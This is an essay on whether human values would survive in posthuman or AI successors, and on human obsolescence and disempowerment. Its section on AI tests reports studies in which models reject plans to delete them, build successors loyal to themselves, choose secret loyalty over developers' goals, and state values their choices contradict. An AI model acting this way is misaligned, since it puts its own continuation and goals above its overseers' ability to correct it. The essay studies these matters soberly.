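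How successors get their values therefore matters a lot. Programmers who wrote out a list of values by hand would almost certainly leave something out. Yudkowsky later put his claim in roughly these terms in *Complexity of value* (2016), about an AI that has to act well without further information from humans. An upload starts with everything in the original brain, including boredom, so the risk comes from later editing. An AI that learns from people is somewhere between the two.

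### Extrapolating what people want

In 2004, Yudkowsky published his own proposal for transmitting human values, called coherent extrapolated volition. A powerful AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had grown up further together. The AI should act where these wishes agree and hold back where they conflict. This resembles Lewis's test, except that a machine applies it to humanity as a whole. The proposal is attractive because successors could keep our standards for improvement without inheriting our present mistakes.

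If two voters disagree about euthanasia because they expect different consequences from legalising it, better information could bring them to agree. But if one thinks that only pleasure ultimately matters and the other thinks that truth matters too, they might know everything and still disagree. *Convergence and Compromise*, a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, accepts that much moral disagreement is really about facts and that people with very different worldviews all want health, wealth and autonomy, but it still predicts only limited convergence. This seems right, because health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, and people who all want them may have incompatible ends.

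If people's extrapolated wishes mostly conflict, an AI following Yudkowsky's proposal would have little to do. The proposal also has the problem of Nora's two visits, because someone has to decide which experiences the imaginary, wiser people have and in what order.

### Hanson on drift

Hanson (2023), in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, thinks these demands are unreasonable because human descendants wouldn't meet them either. He argues that humans are culturally very flexible, and that their cultures have changed at a rate that roughly follows technological and economic change, which will probably become more than fifty times faster within a century or so. He concludes that our descendants will soon have very different values, even if nobody builds advanced AI. He imagines a decade that brings as much cultural change as a thousand years would at present rates, leaving older people to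 live among powerful strangers.

Hanson (2021), in *On Evolved Values*, expects that with enough further evolution our descendants will simply and knowingly value having more descendants. Most people now want sex, children, status and company, which led to descendants in the conditions where these desires evolved, but they don't try to have as many descendants as possible. Hanson expects this to change because a direct goal adapts better to new conditions. He thinks his prediction applies to biological and artificial descendants alike, and under any government. If a world state decided who could reproduce, selection would favour those who were good at influencing the state.

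This fits badly with Hanson's later account of AIs handing down love, art and democracy. Both can be true if the inheritance is temporary, but that would be little comfort to people who want those things to last. Hanson admits his prediction is disturbing. The only way he sees to avoid this outcome is to stop evolution, which would take a strong worldwide government and might cause civilisation to decay.

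Hanson notes that most people trust human descendants far more than AIs to keep our values, and says they can't explain why. His own essay *Our Big Oops* suggests an explanation. He writes that cultures drift partly at random and partly back towards an inherited human nature. As societies become rich, for example, they lose some of the discipline that farming required and return to the travel, leisure and promiscuity of foragers. Humans share the biology that pulls them back, but an AI or a heavily edited upload might not. Early AIs that learned from people would share some of our habits, but might have nothing to restore them once lost.

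In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson also says that cultural drift has become dangerous. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and neighbours quickly replaced any that went badly wrong. Now there is close to a single worldwide elite culture, and cultures hardly ever die. Since maladaptive lineages disappear, he objects that our norms are becoming less adaptive, not that they are moving further from what we would endorse. In an interview with Faggella in *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, he applies the same standard to successors. A value must be adaptive to survive, but values that nobody today would want to survive can also be adaptive.

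The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies to Hanson in an essay series on otherness and control. Hanson often asks whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks failed to make their descendants more Greek. Carlsmith answers that almost everyone is glad of the process that produced their own values. Beings who wanted to maximise suffering, for example, would be glad that we hadn't stopped them from existing. He thinks a better test is whether the *Greeks* would be glad on reflection. If we could explain to Aristotle why slavery is wrong and he came to agree, then preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

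Hanson can't easily use that defence, because he thinks reason had little to do with how values changed. If the Greeks would have been horrified by us even after full reflection, their example suggests that we will be horrified by our descendants too, which isn't reassuring. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson exaggerates how horrified the Greeks would be. He also accepts the uncomfortable consequence that if ordinary human drift would lead to a worthless future, people who care about the future have a reason to control what later humans value, as well as what AIs value.

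Some of the disagreement depends on what counts as a value. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz recounts a debate in which Hanson's opponent says that she enjoys broccoli and wouldn't mind coming to enjoy some other food, but would mind losing the underlying value of eating food she likes. Human values could survive enormous changes in taste if they are described abstractly enough. But the description can become too abstract, because if all she wants is for future beings to get what they want, a civilisation devoted to making paperclips will satisfy her.

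### When worthwhile lives are a disadvantage

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom looks at how competition could eliminate what we value even without a disaster. He calls beings "eudaemonic" if they are conscious and do worthwhile things for their own sake. A eudaemonic upload that spends its evenings on music and conversation might lose out to rivals that work all night.

One of his scenarios explains how the dazzling but empty society in Hughes's quotation could come about. Uploads first hire a specialised module to do their arithmetic, and later hire others to handle their language and make their personal decisions. More efficient uploads gradually outcompete those who prefer to do these things themselves. Eventually there may be no complete minds left, and perhaps no consciousness. In a second scenario, the workers remain conscious but do only repetitive work.

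Bostrom points out that people now have far fewer children than they could support, and that a human child takes many years to mature. An upload could copy itself at once, so a population of uploads might double within days and drive incomes down to subsistence. Uploads that spent resources on hobbies could then make fewer copies of themselves. Bostrom considers whether play and art might survive as signals of health or talent, as a peacock's tail does. But uploads would have no need for sexual display, and an auditor could inspect a client's abilities directly. Some signals of this kind, such as gang violence, aren't worth preserving anyway.

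Bostrom argues only that past progress doesn't rule any of this out, not that it will happen. He thinks that markets alone would not protect eudaemonic agents. Their rivals could rob them, their own preferences might change, and each person who wanted such beings to exist in the distant future could leave someone else to pay for them. He proposes taxing ruthless agents and subsidising eudaemonic ones. Any country that did this alone would fall behind its rivals, so he concludes that the policy would need a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. This could be a world government, a stable alliance, or even a shared moral code with some means of enforcement.

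### Three illustrative models

The three models below use simple arithmetic and hypothetical figures to show which assumptions matter in these arguments.

If each new generation, or each new version of an AI, keeps 95 per cent of the previous one's values, the share of the original values left after *n* steps is 0.95ⁿ. That is under half after 14 steps and about 8 per cent after 50.

This result assumes that the rate of loss is constant and that nothing lost comes back. If 99 per cent survived each step, the share remaining would take 69 steps to fall below half. If the loss itself halved at every step, from 5 per cent to 2.5 and so on, about 90 per cent would survive forever. Bostrom imagines something like this for a space-faring civilisation whose checks on its offspring keep improving. Values last this way only if the loss approaches zero fast enough. The size of the loss in today's AI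 systems has to be measured.

The model also treats all values as equal, but if Yudkowsky is right, some are indispensable. Suppose there are twenty of these, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of surviving a step. The chance that all twenty survive is about 36 per cent after one step and about 13 per cent after two.

**Losses with repair.** Each step still loses 5 per cent of the remaining original values, but it also restores 5 per cent of the missing ones. If the present share is *s*, the next is 0.95*s* + 0.05(1 − *s*). Starting from 100 per cent, the share falls to 61 per cent after 14 steps and eventually settles at 50 per cent, where losses and repairs are equal. If each step restored 20 per cent of the missing values, the share would settle at 80 per cent; if it restored 1 per cent, at about 17 per cent.

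Whether successors would keep human values depends on whether something corrects drift in those values. *Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026), which proposes an ethics for humans and AIs, appeals to a theorem from information theory to argue that later minds will gradually lose their connection with earlier ones. By this theorem, information about the first link in a chain can't increase as it passes along the chain. But the information need not shrink, since perfect copies lose nothing, and the theorem doesn't apply if a later generation can go back to the original. A shared biology or a library of old books could therefore correct the drift, provided that descendants still had the biology or still cared what was in the books.

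Even if nobody's values change, agents who spend part of their income on what humans value can lose their share of wealth to agents who reinvest everything. If the first group's wealth grows by 4 per cent per period and the second's by 5 per cent, the first group's share falls from 99 per cent to less than half after about 480 periods.

| Steps or periods | Copying with losses: original values kept | Losses with repair: original values kept | Unequal growth: wealth of first group |
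|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| 14 | 49% | 61% | 98.9% |
| 50 | 8% | 50% | 98.4% |
| 480 | almost 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 50% | 0.7% |

Hardly anyone would notice a problem during the first fifty periods of unequal growth. If the second group had started with only a millionth of all wealth, it would have taken longer but still overtaken the first after about 1,440 periods. Bostrom therefore doesn't think that preventing new ruthless agents would be enough if a few already existed.

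After 480 periods, the first group is about 150 million times richer than at the start, assuming that resources allow such growth. Bostrom would still call this outcome a disaster, because the other group, which is even richer, has taken resources that could have supported better lives. Someone who only wanted good lives to continue could be content with it, as long as the other group left the first alone.

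The model assumes that the gap in growth never closes. If the gap were 0.1 percentage points instead of 1, the second group would take about 4,800 periods to gain the majority. If friendship and curiosity made people more productive, there might be no gap, or the first group might grow faster. A tax of just under 1 per cent of the second group's wealth each period would hold the shares steady if it were enforced everywhere that group could live.

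### Why approval at every step is not enough

A transhumanist might accept changes in values as long as each generation approves of the next change, but the first generation may still reject the values that eventually result.

Suppose the first generation spends 60 hours a week on music, friends and other things they value for their own sake. They think 59 would be slightly better, because a little more work would do them good. Their children grow up with 59 hours and think 58 would be ideal. If every later generation also gets the one-hour cut it wants, then after sixty steps nobody spends any time on music or friends.

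The first generation wanted 59 hours. By its standard, 58 is no better than the original 60, and anything lower is worse than never having started. Nobody was deceived or coerced. The process continued below 59 because each generation's ideal changed with its circumstances.

Bostrom suggests a remedy he calls a safety pact. Before changing herself, an upload gives trusted friends the power to reverse the change if she would not have approved of it beforehand. She could also give this power to an unmodified copy of herself. A copy of someone from the first generation would have stopped the loss of leisure at once. But like the boy of eight, this overseer might also have reversed an education in string quartets. Letting the overseer learn about each change before judging it removes this problem, but the overseer's own ideals may then start to shift.

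### The price of keeping values fixed

Engineers might one day preserve values almost perfectly. Bostrom mentions error-correcting codes, repeated checks on every copied mind, and encryption that would make almost any random change destroy the copy. These measures would not stop minds from changing as they learn, grow or combine with others. To prevent that, a society would have to ban experiments and reorganisation, and he calls the result a "fossilized world" that seems undesirable in itself.

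Fixing our successors' values permanently could do even greater moral harm. If the Athenians of Aristotle's time had been able to do this to their descendants, the fixed values would have included the acceptance of slavery. Some of our own values are presumably wrong too, and we don't know which.

Random drift does not solve the problem of inherited mistakes, because it removes good values at the same rate. Suppose that a generation has 100 values, of which 10 are mistakes. Perfect copying keeps all 10 mistakes forever. If each generation instead passes on a random 95 per cent of its values, about 5 mistakes remain after 14 generations, but so do only about 44 of the 90 good values. A process helps if it discards mistakes faster than good values. If each generation kept 99.9 per cent of the good values and 95 per cent of the mistakes, about 86 good values and fewer than one mistake would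 remain after 50 generations. Argument and experience sometimes work this way, but much less reliably.

Carlsmith and Yudkowsky would both leave room for moral progress. Successors would need to keep our ways of recognising a mistake but could change particular verdicts. This is more attractive than freezing the verdicts, but the methods may contain errors too. Fixing the methods could make a bad one permanent, but if successors can revise them, something like the loss of leisure could happen to the methods themselves, with each generation slightly changing what counts as a good reason.

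People who care less about preserving human values will accept more risk that successors lose them. *Disentangling Our Terminal and Instrumental Values* compares Yudkowsky with Hanson and suggests that the wish to keep one's values may have begun as a means to survival or power and later become an end in itself. It leans towards Hanson because people tend to exaggerate how many of their goals are ends. That gives Nora a reason to examine her attachment to particular human customs, but a weaker reason to stop caring whether future beings are cruel, since she opposes cruelty for its own sake.

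Hendrycks offers a way to weigh preservation against other goods. In his theory, an agent multiplies each being's well-being by how much of the agent's own pattern that being carries, including memories and relationships as well as values. Growing up counts as growth if enough of your pattern remains for the later benefits to be mostly yours. If you abandon your deepest values for money, the benefits go to a near-stranger. If the first generation took its weights from the figures for copying with losses, the fiftieth would have to be about thirteen times as well off as the first to matter as much to it. This weighting discourages drift without forbidding it, but it also gives less weight to descendants who have corrected our mistakes, since they differ from us too.

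Transhumanists who prize individual choice face a further trade-off between that freedom and preserving human values. A woman free to redesign her mind could remove her boredom or her conscience and make a million copies of the result. A regime that wanted to preserve human values would have to forbid this or make it expensive, and Bostrom admits that a singleton might become a permanent worldwide tyranny. He hopes that taxes and subsidies would interfere less than bans. Libertarians who object to taxing anyone for other people's enhancements would presumably object to these measures too.

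A more modest policy would preserve a detailed record of present human values, and perhaps some unmodified minds, without giving either any authority. Later generations could consult them and restore any values they thought they had been wrong to lose. This would avoid imposing our errors on them, but it would work only as long as they were still interested in consulting earlier values.

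## What tests of AI systems show about passing on values

Arithmetic with invented figures can't show how much of our values successors would lose, but researchers have begun to measure what present AI systems inherit and pass on. These systems are the only artificial candidates for successors that anyone can test. The results bear on a hopeful claim that Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports from a 2025 symposium. A researcher from an AI laboratory said there that the human spirit would live on, because AI had learned from human text.

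A language model learns to predict the next words in human writing, and *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) points out that those words depend partly on what the writers valued. For example, if a story describes a boy who finds his grandmother's lost ring, most readers expect him to give it back. A model that predicts this has learned something about honesty or love.

But a model could use what it has picked up in different ways. It might only imitate how people talk about values, for instance by writing a moving paragraph about keeping promises. It might also act on those values, and keep a promise when breaking it would finish a task sooner. Even then, it might stop doing so after engineers retrained it, or fail to pass the habit on to a model it helped train. For the human spirit to live on in any sense that would reassure Nora, the values would have to affect what AI systems do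 and last from one system to the next.

### What models say they prefer

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders, in case a model tended to answer "A" regardless of the outcomes. Here, a model "prefers" the outcome it picks more often, whether or not it cares about anything.

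They then looked for scores that would explain the choices. Each outcome *x* has an average score μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which allows for some inconsistency, and the chance that a model picks *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns a gap between scores into a probability. Equal scores give a chance of 50 per cent. If *x* scores one point more than *y* and each has a variance of 0.5, the chance is about 84 per cent.

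No set of scores would fit arbitrary answers well. The fit improved as models grew, and the largest models' preferences were circular (*x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*) in fewer than 1 per cent of the triples sampled. Larger models' scores were also more alike. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from much the same text, which would support the idea that they inherit something from it.

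Some of the findings would horrify most of the people who wrote that text. The team fitted a curve, *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*, to the scores for *N* units of each good and worked out which quantities of two goods a model treated as equal. By this method, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of certain humans. When asked directly, it may deny preferring one country's people to another's, so a model can state decent values while making choices that imply different ones.

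The exact exchange rates vary with the task in which a model makes the choice. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, ran a smaller version of the test on five models, with 50 outcomes. The models made choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation between contexts of 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order. But for a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was about two and a half times the lowest. Human life and self-preservation were among the least stable subjects. In a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. In a video script it did so for two regions, and in the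 other three contexts for none.

A 2.5-fold shift would still leave a ten-to-one ratio unequal. But averaged over the five models, the least stable tenth of pairs shifted by a factor of at least 22. Trhlik and colleagues did not retest GPT-4o, so it is unclear whether its apparent preference for Japanese lives depends on context. People's answers also change with the setting, so these shifts don't prove that models lack values, but they do mean that a reassuring result in one setting is weak evidence about another.

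### Whose values models inherit

Talk of "the human spirit" also suggests that there is a single one to inherit. Mazeika and colleagues compared models' scores for 150 American policies with those of more than thirty politicians and party averages, which they simulated with another model. Most models clustered closely together on the left. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites research that found near-perfect agreement between the values different models state, and far less agreement between people. Humans disagree about euthanasia, religion and what children owe their parents. A successor that had absorbed one narrow set of answers would preserve some people's outlook but lose the disagreement between people.

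The results also don't fit very well with the simplest explanation, that a model takes on the outlook of the country where its developers work. When Trhlik and colleagues asked which countries had better vibes or more interesting cultures, the French, Chinese and American models from Mistral, Alibaba and Anthropic all leaned towards poorer countries. All five models moved further towards poorer countries in the video script. The part of human culture that a model reflects seems to depend on the situation as well as on its training.

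Developers can also choose which values to encourage. Mazeika and colleagues used profiles from the US census to simulate an assembly of citizens, then altered a model's preferences to match the assembly's. This reduced the model's political bias, including on questions outside its training. The assembly's preferences may well be a fairer inheritance than those a model picks up from the web, but someone would still have chosen them for the model.

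### Whether models act on what they say

People who care about a cause usually make more effort when it stands to gain. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven AI models behave similarly. They first confirmed that the models' stated preferences were coherent, since scores fitted to some choices predicted others with 94 per cent accuracy. They then asked the models to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for a competition. If an entry won, the sponsor would pay for a particular outcome, which came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other.

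A panel of judge models, which did not see the promise, compared the entries in 8,400 pairs. Excluding ties, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. The models writing the entries could evidently have done better, because entries written after an explicit appeal to do well won 76.8 per cent of comparisons. They also wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful, even after the researchers excluded outright refusals. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so deliberately instilled values may affect a model's work when the unplanned preferences that Mazeika and colleagues found do not.

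The null result may have a more favorable explanation. The model might work equally well whatever cause benefits, as a conscientious translator does for clients whose charities she dislikes, or it might not treat the sponsor's promise as real. Zhou and Ackerman also cite earlier research in which preferences did predict a model's advice on donations and which requests it refused. Still, their result makes it risky to infer a successor's conduct from the values it professes.

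Besides training models on human text, several developers publish written rules for how their models should behave. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models follow such rules. The team wrote 2,360 prompts, with help from GPT-4.1, to test rules from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and gave them to 16 models from six developers. In the main comparison, each company's model was judged against that company's rules by another of its own models. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Anthropic scored 0.816, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64. These scores don't show how often models break the rules in everyday use, because the team deliberately included prompts of varying difficulty, and the models are now old.

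Some of the low scores reveal a problem with the rules instead. Under one OpenAI rule, a model should try to prevent imminent harm, but also give only generic advice and admit that it lacks training. In one test, models explained how to perform CPR on someone who needed it, and the judge models marked them down for breaking the rule. Ahmed and colleagues think the judges followed the rule's wording but missed its purpose. Developers increasingly use such judgements to train new models. A successor trained on these would learn to withhold instructions that could save a life, although the rule's writers wanted the opposite. This is a small, real example of Yudkowsky's worry about values that somebody has to write down.

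### What survives further training

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of human text more directly by changing it. They trained four versions of a small model from scratch, each on about 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and varied only the text about AI. One version was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, the team added millions of documents about AIs behaving badly in one case and well in the other, which made up about 1 per cent of the training data.

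The models then answered 4,174 questions with two options each. One question told the model to design its own successor, which it could make either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The table gives the share of answers in which each version picked the bad option. The added documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

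| What the model read about AI | Situations like those in the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Given two options, the model trained on ordinary text picked the bad one only slightly less often than chance, though an average near 50 per cent may hide firm answers in both directions. Training on an enormous amount of human writing had evidently not taught it that an AI should behave well. Removing what people write about AI from the training text improved its choices, perhaps because so much of that writing is about machines that lie or kill. The biggest improvement came from adding documents about well-behaved AIs, most of them written by other AI models. These results don't fit easily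 with the idea that training on human text is enough to pass the human spirit on to AI.

The effect survived mild retraining. Tice and colleagues gave all four versions the same further training in conversation and safety. When the models were also prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on text about good AIs picked the bad option in 9 per cent of cases and the ordinary version in 34 per cent. But the version trained on text about bad AIs also ended up better behaved than the ordinary one, so the early training did not determine later behaviour in any simple way. The good examples also failed to prevent a known problem in which training a model on a narrow set of unsafe answers can make it behave badly in general.

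These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and the team lacked the resources to repeat the training with different random starting points. The further training was also much simpler than the training large laboratories do. The results show that values, or at least habits of choice, can outlast retraining, but they don't show that the values in ordinary human text usually do.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) tracks the values expressed by successive GPT, Qwen and Llama models. These values cluster more tightly in later releases, and alignment training shifts them in different directions in different models. Because the developers changed the data and methods between releases, the results don't show what each generation would have inherited without those changes.

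### What one model passes to another

AI systems are increasingly trained on text written by other AI systems, so a successor might learn about human values only indirectly, through one or many earlier systems. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues discovered that a model can pass on a trait through seemingly unrelated data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer containing anything but numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. The student is sometimes more likely to say "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

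Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, extended this to ten generations. In each of three separate lines, they trained a small Qwen model to prefer owls, used numbers it generated to train a fresh copy of the original model, used that copy's numbers to train another, and so on. When asked to choose an animal, the first teachers mentioned owls every time, the first students in 55.6 per cent of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1 per cent. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

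If every generation had lost as much as the first, about 0.3 per cent would have remained after ten, but after the first step the average loss was only about 10 per cent per generation. The simple models of drift need a figure of this kind, but this one is unsuitable because a liking for owls isn't a moral value, and because the researchers filtered out all words, whereas people who wanted to preserve honesty would presumably try to teach it. Vo and colleagues also chose two of their three lines because the teachers produced plenty of usable numbers. In another line, where the teacher mostly answered in words, too little data survived the filter to pass on the trait.

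They also found that a trait could persist without appearing in a model's answers. Qwen models normally begin each conversation with a standard hidden instruction. Without it, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their measured internal activity was still shifted in the teachers' direction on every question. When the researchers added a tenth-generation model's internal shift to the original model, that model began to mention owls, even without the instruction. A developer who looked only at answers could therefore wrongly conclude that a value had disappeared. Whether its persistence was good or bad might depend on whether the value was something like kindness or contempt for people.

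This channel may be too fragile to matter much for real successors. Vo and colleagues trained a small set of numbers added to the student model, but Nief and colleagues found that the effect vanished when they adjusted all of the student's internal numbers instead. The effect also depended on the standard instruction. With one setting, a model trained this way to prefer wolves named them in 50.4 per cent of answers when the instruction was present and in 12.9 per cent when it was absent, compared with 8.9 per cent for the untrained model. In the original experiments, the effect generally occurred only when teacher and student started from the same model, so it would be a poor way to pass values on to a machine of a new design.

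Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, tested what a model chooses to pass on, rather than what it leaks by accident. They trained five models to use "I" for one of five things: the model's internal numbers, the process now running, its family of models, its goal or its preferences. The training examples stated only what the model was and when it would cease to exist, without any wishes or value judgements.

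The models nevertheless became protective of whatever they had learned to identify with. Those that identified with their internal numbers became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a plan to delete them, compared with 8 points for those that identified with their goal. Before training, the models judged an identical copy to be themselves in fewer than 1 per cent of answers. After training, those that identified with a goal did so in 80 per cent, and they approved a shutdown in favour of such a copy in 95 per cent. People have argued for decades about whether Nora would survive as a copy, but training on 1,200 short dialogues can apparently change a model's answer to the same question about itself.

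Hao and Ho also told the models that only some of their features could carry over to a new system. Most were much more likely than before to rank the feature they identified with as their first choice. Models that identified with their preferences, the feature closest to values, ranked them first only 4 points more often, but were 26 points more likely to include them among the three features they could keep. When given control over a successor, the trained models tended to build it as a continuation of themselves.

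These tests used written scenarios, and models might choose differently if they had real control. If they did behave this way, they would pass on the values they actually had, including any inhuman exchange rates, so human values would survive only if the first model held enough of them. Larger models in the study by Mazeika and colleagues also gave lower scores to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed, though the researchers stress that this doesn't show models resisting retraining.

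### Whether the systems hold values at all

None of these experiments can establish that a model has values of its own. On Lewis's theory, a value is something you would want to want, and a record of choices doesn't show whether the model wants anything. Mazeika and colleagues could partly predict a model's preferences from its internal activity, so the scores seem to correspond to something inside the model. But a chess program also contains scores for positions, and few people think it cares who wins. Hao and Ho deliberately leave the question open and study only behaviour.

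This is enough for many purposes. Someone whose hospital relies on an AI needs it to treat patients well, whether or not it cares about them. But this wouldn't fulfil the hope that our spirit will live on, because a civilisation of machines could follow every human custom and still be the empty society that Bostrom described.

These results are also hard to extend to future systems. In one study, larger models had more coherent preferences, which suggests that stronger systems will have more definite values. In the study of contexts, the smallest model changed its answers least and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed them most, which suggests that definite values may not be stable. Five models are too few to establish a trend, and either pattern could fail to hold in a system that trained itself or detected that it was being tested.

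These tests apply even less to enhanced humans, who would get their values from bodies, families and years of living with other people rather than from predicting text. An upload would start with those values already in place. A woman who took a drug to sharpen her memory would not have been through anything like a language model's retraining, so evidence about her values would have to come from people who had taken the drug.

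## Obsolescence and replacement of human beings

Successors who kept every human value could still make ordinary people obsolete. Writers on transhumanism use "obsolete" to describe at least four different losses, often without saying which they mean.

| What humans lose | A case in which they lose it but not the next thing | What it would take to lose the next thing too |
|---|---|---|
| **Economic use:** nobody will pay for human work | Pensioners no longer work, but they vote, and politicians court them. | Whoever produces the wealth also takes power. |
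| **Political control:** humans no longer decide how society develops | Parents decide everything for a baby but put its interests first. | Whoever rules puts their own interests before ours. |
| **Moral priority:** human interests no longer come first | Most people put their own interests well before those of deer, but there are still millions of deer. | Whoever comes first wants everything that keeps us alive, and takes it. |
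| **Existence:** the last human dies | | |

None of these losses leads to the next without the extra premise in the last column. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar point about AI risk. It separates extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people may be alive and even prosperous but can never regain influence over the future. Evidence that AI could cause severe disruption isn't yet evidence that it could cause extinction, because people are spread across very different places and some might adapt.

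Political control also comes in degrees. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so people can lose it at one level and keep it at another. For example, a town's residents may still be able to vote for cheaper electricity even if they don't understand how an AI runs their power grid.

Moral priority differs from the other three because it is partly a question of what is right. Slave-owners gave their slaves' interests almost no weight, but those interests mattered just as much as anyone's. If our successors stopped caring about us, that wouldn't mean we mattered less.

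### Each generation outdated by the next

Enhancement could make people obsolete even if machines never replaced workers. In *Yesterday's Child*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2019) points out that significant genetic enhancement would probably require editing an embryo, so each person could have it only once. If the technology keeps improving, children conceived in 2035 will have better enhancements than those conceived in 2030, and those conceived in 2040 will have better ones still.

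Suppose that each year's embryos gain one IQ point over the previous year's, and that scores within a year vary as they do now, with a standard deviation of 15. A twenty-year-old woman who is average for her birth year is then 20 points behind the average newborn. When those newborns start work at twenty, she is forty, and about 91 per cent of them outscore her. When she is sixty, she is 40 points behind the average new recruit of twenty, and more than 99 per cent of these recruits outscore her.

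Sparrow expects employers to prefer the newest workers to an older genetically enhanced woman, even if she is still as clever as she was at twenty and has decades of experience. Most people would therefore have a few good years followed by a lifelong decline in income and status. An earlier article, Sparrow (2015), *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, calls this an "enhanced rat race". Parents would suffer too, since their daughter would soon rank below younger children by the standard they used to choose her genes. They could always have given her better genes by waiting another year, so there would never be a good time to conceive.

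Sparrow distinguishes genetic obsolescence from the way older people already lose jobs to younger ones with newer skills. He argues that workers can retrain, that an outdated skill affects only one part of a person's life, and that people think of their genes as closer to who they are. He also thinks that obsolescence would make people more like products, which strengthens Habermas's worry about designed children. Manufactured things become obsolete because a later model serves their makers' purpose better. If parents and employers ranked generations this way, they would be treating people as if they too had a single purpose.

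Sparrow's argument about products is less convincing than his argument about jobs. He accepts that obsolete people would still choose their own ends, which no product does. An employer can think that a woman's genes are out of date without thinking that she is, much as a doctor can regret a patient's weak heart without thinking less of the patient. Sparrow doubts that most people would maintain this distinction, but he says that only research on people who had become obsolete could settle such questions.

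His argument also depends on how fast the technology improves. Zuk, Kostick and Lázaro-Muñoz (2019) note in *Could Genetic Enhancement Really Lead to Obsolescence?* that he assumes rapid progress only for the sake of argument. *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative* calls this assumption an "empirical speculation" that some other writers reject. In many countries, average IQ scores rose by about 0.3 points a year during much of the twentieth century, though psychologists dispute how much of this was a real gain in intelligence. At that rate, the woman of sixty would be 12 points behind, a disadvantage that would be unlikely to end her career.

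Sparrow argues that without rapid progress, genetic enhancement is decades away and debating it is not very urgent. This is a fair argument against enthusiasts who promise large gains soon. They face a trade-off, because the faster enhancement improves, the sooner each enhanced person falls behind. A replaceable memory chip would avoid the problem of having only one chance at enhancement, but its owner would have to keep buying new models for the rest of her life.

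### Losing influence without an attack

People with outdated genes would still be competing with other people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how AI could leave all humans without influence, even if every machine did what its owner asked.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people, which they think may matter more. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP goes to workers, so companies need people both to make things and to buy them. Governments need citizens to pay taxes and staff the army, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, and it tends to disappear if it ruins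 them.

If AI could do people's work better and more cheaply, the powerful would have much less reason to look after them. A firm that insisted on human managers would lose customers to one that didn't, and states would face the same pressure from their rivals.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose that the economy grows tenfold while humans' share of it falls from 100 to 20 per cent. People are then twice as rich as before but direct only a fifth of economic activity, so their disempowerment is relative. It becomes absolute if AI firms also bid up the price of land and energy. If those prices rise fivefold, people can buy only 40 per cent as much land and energy as before, and the poorest may be unable to afford food despite the economy's growth. Kulveit and colleagues think humans could plausibly die out in this way, because human survival requires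 a lot of resources and the loss of influence would be worldwide and permanent.

A government could tax AI firms and share out the money. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, recommends concentrating the payments on people who lose their jobs, and expects humans to keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government that supports its citizens, instead of relying on their taxes, needs them less and has more power over them. They compare such a government to "rentier states", which get most of their revenue from oil or similar sources and can ignore their citizens.

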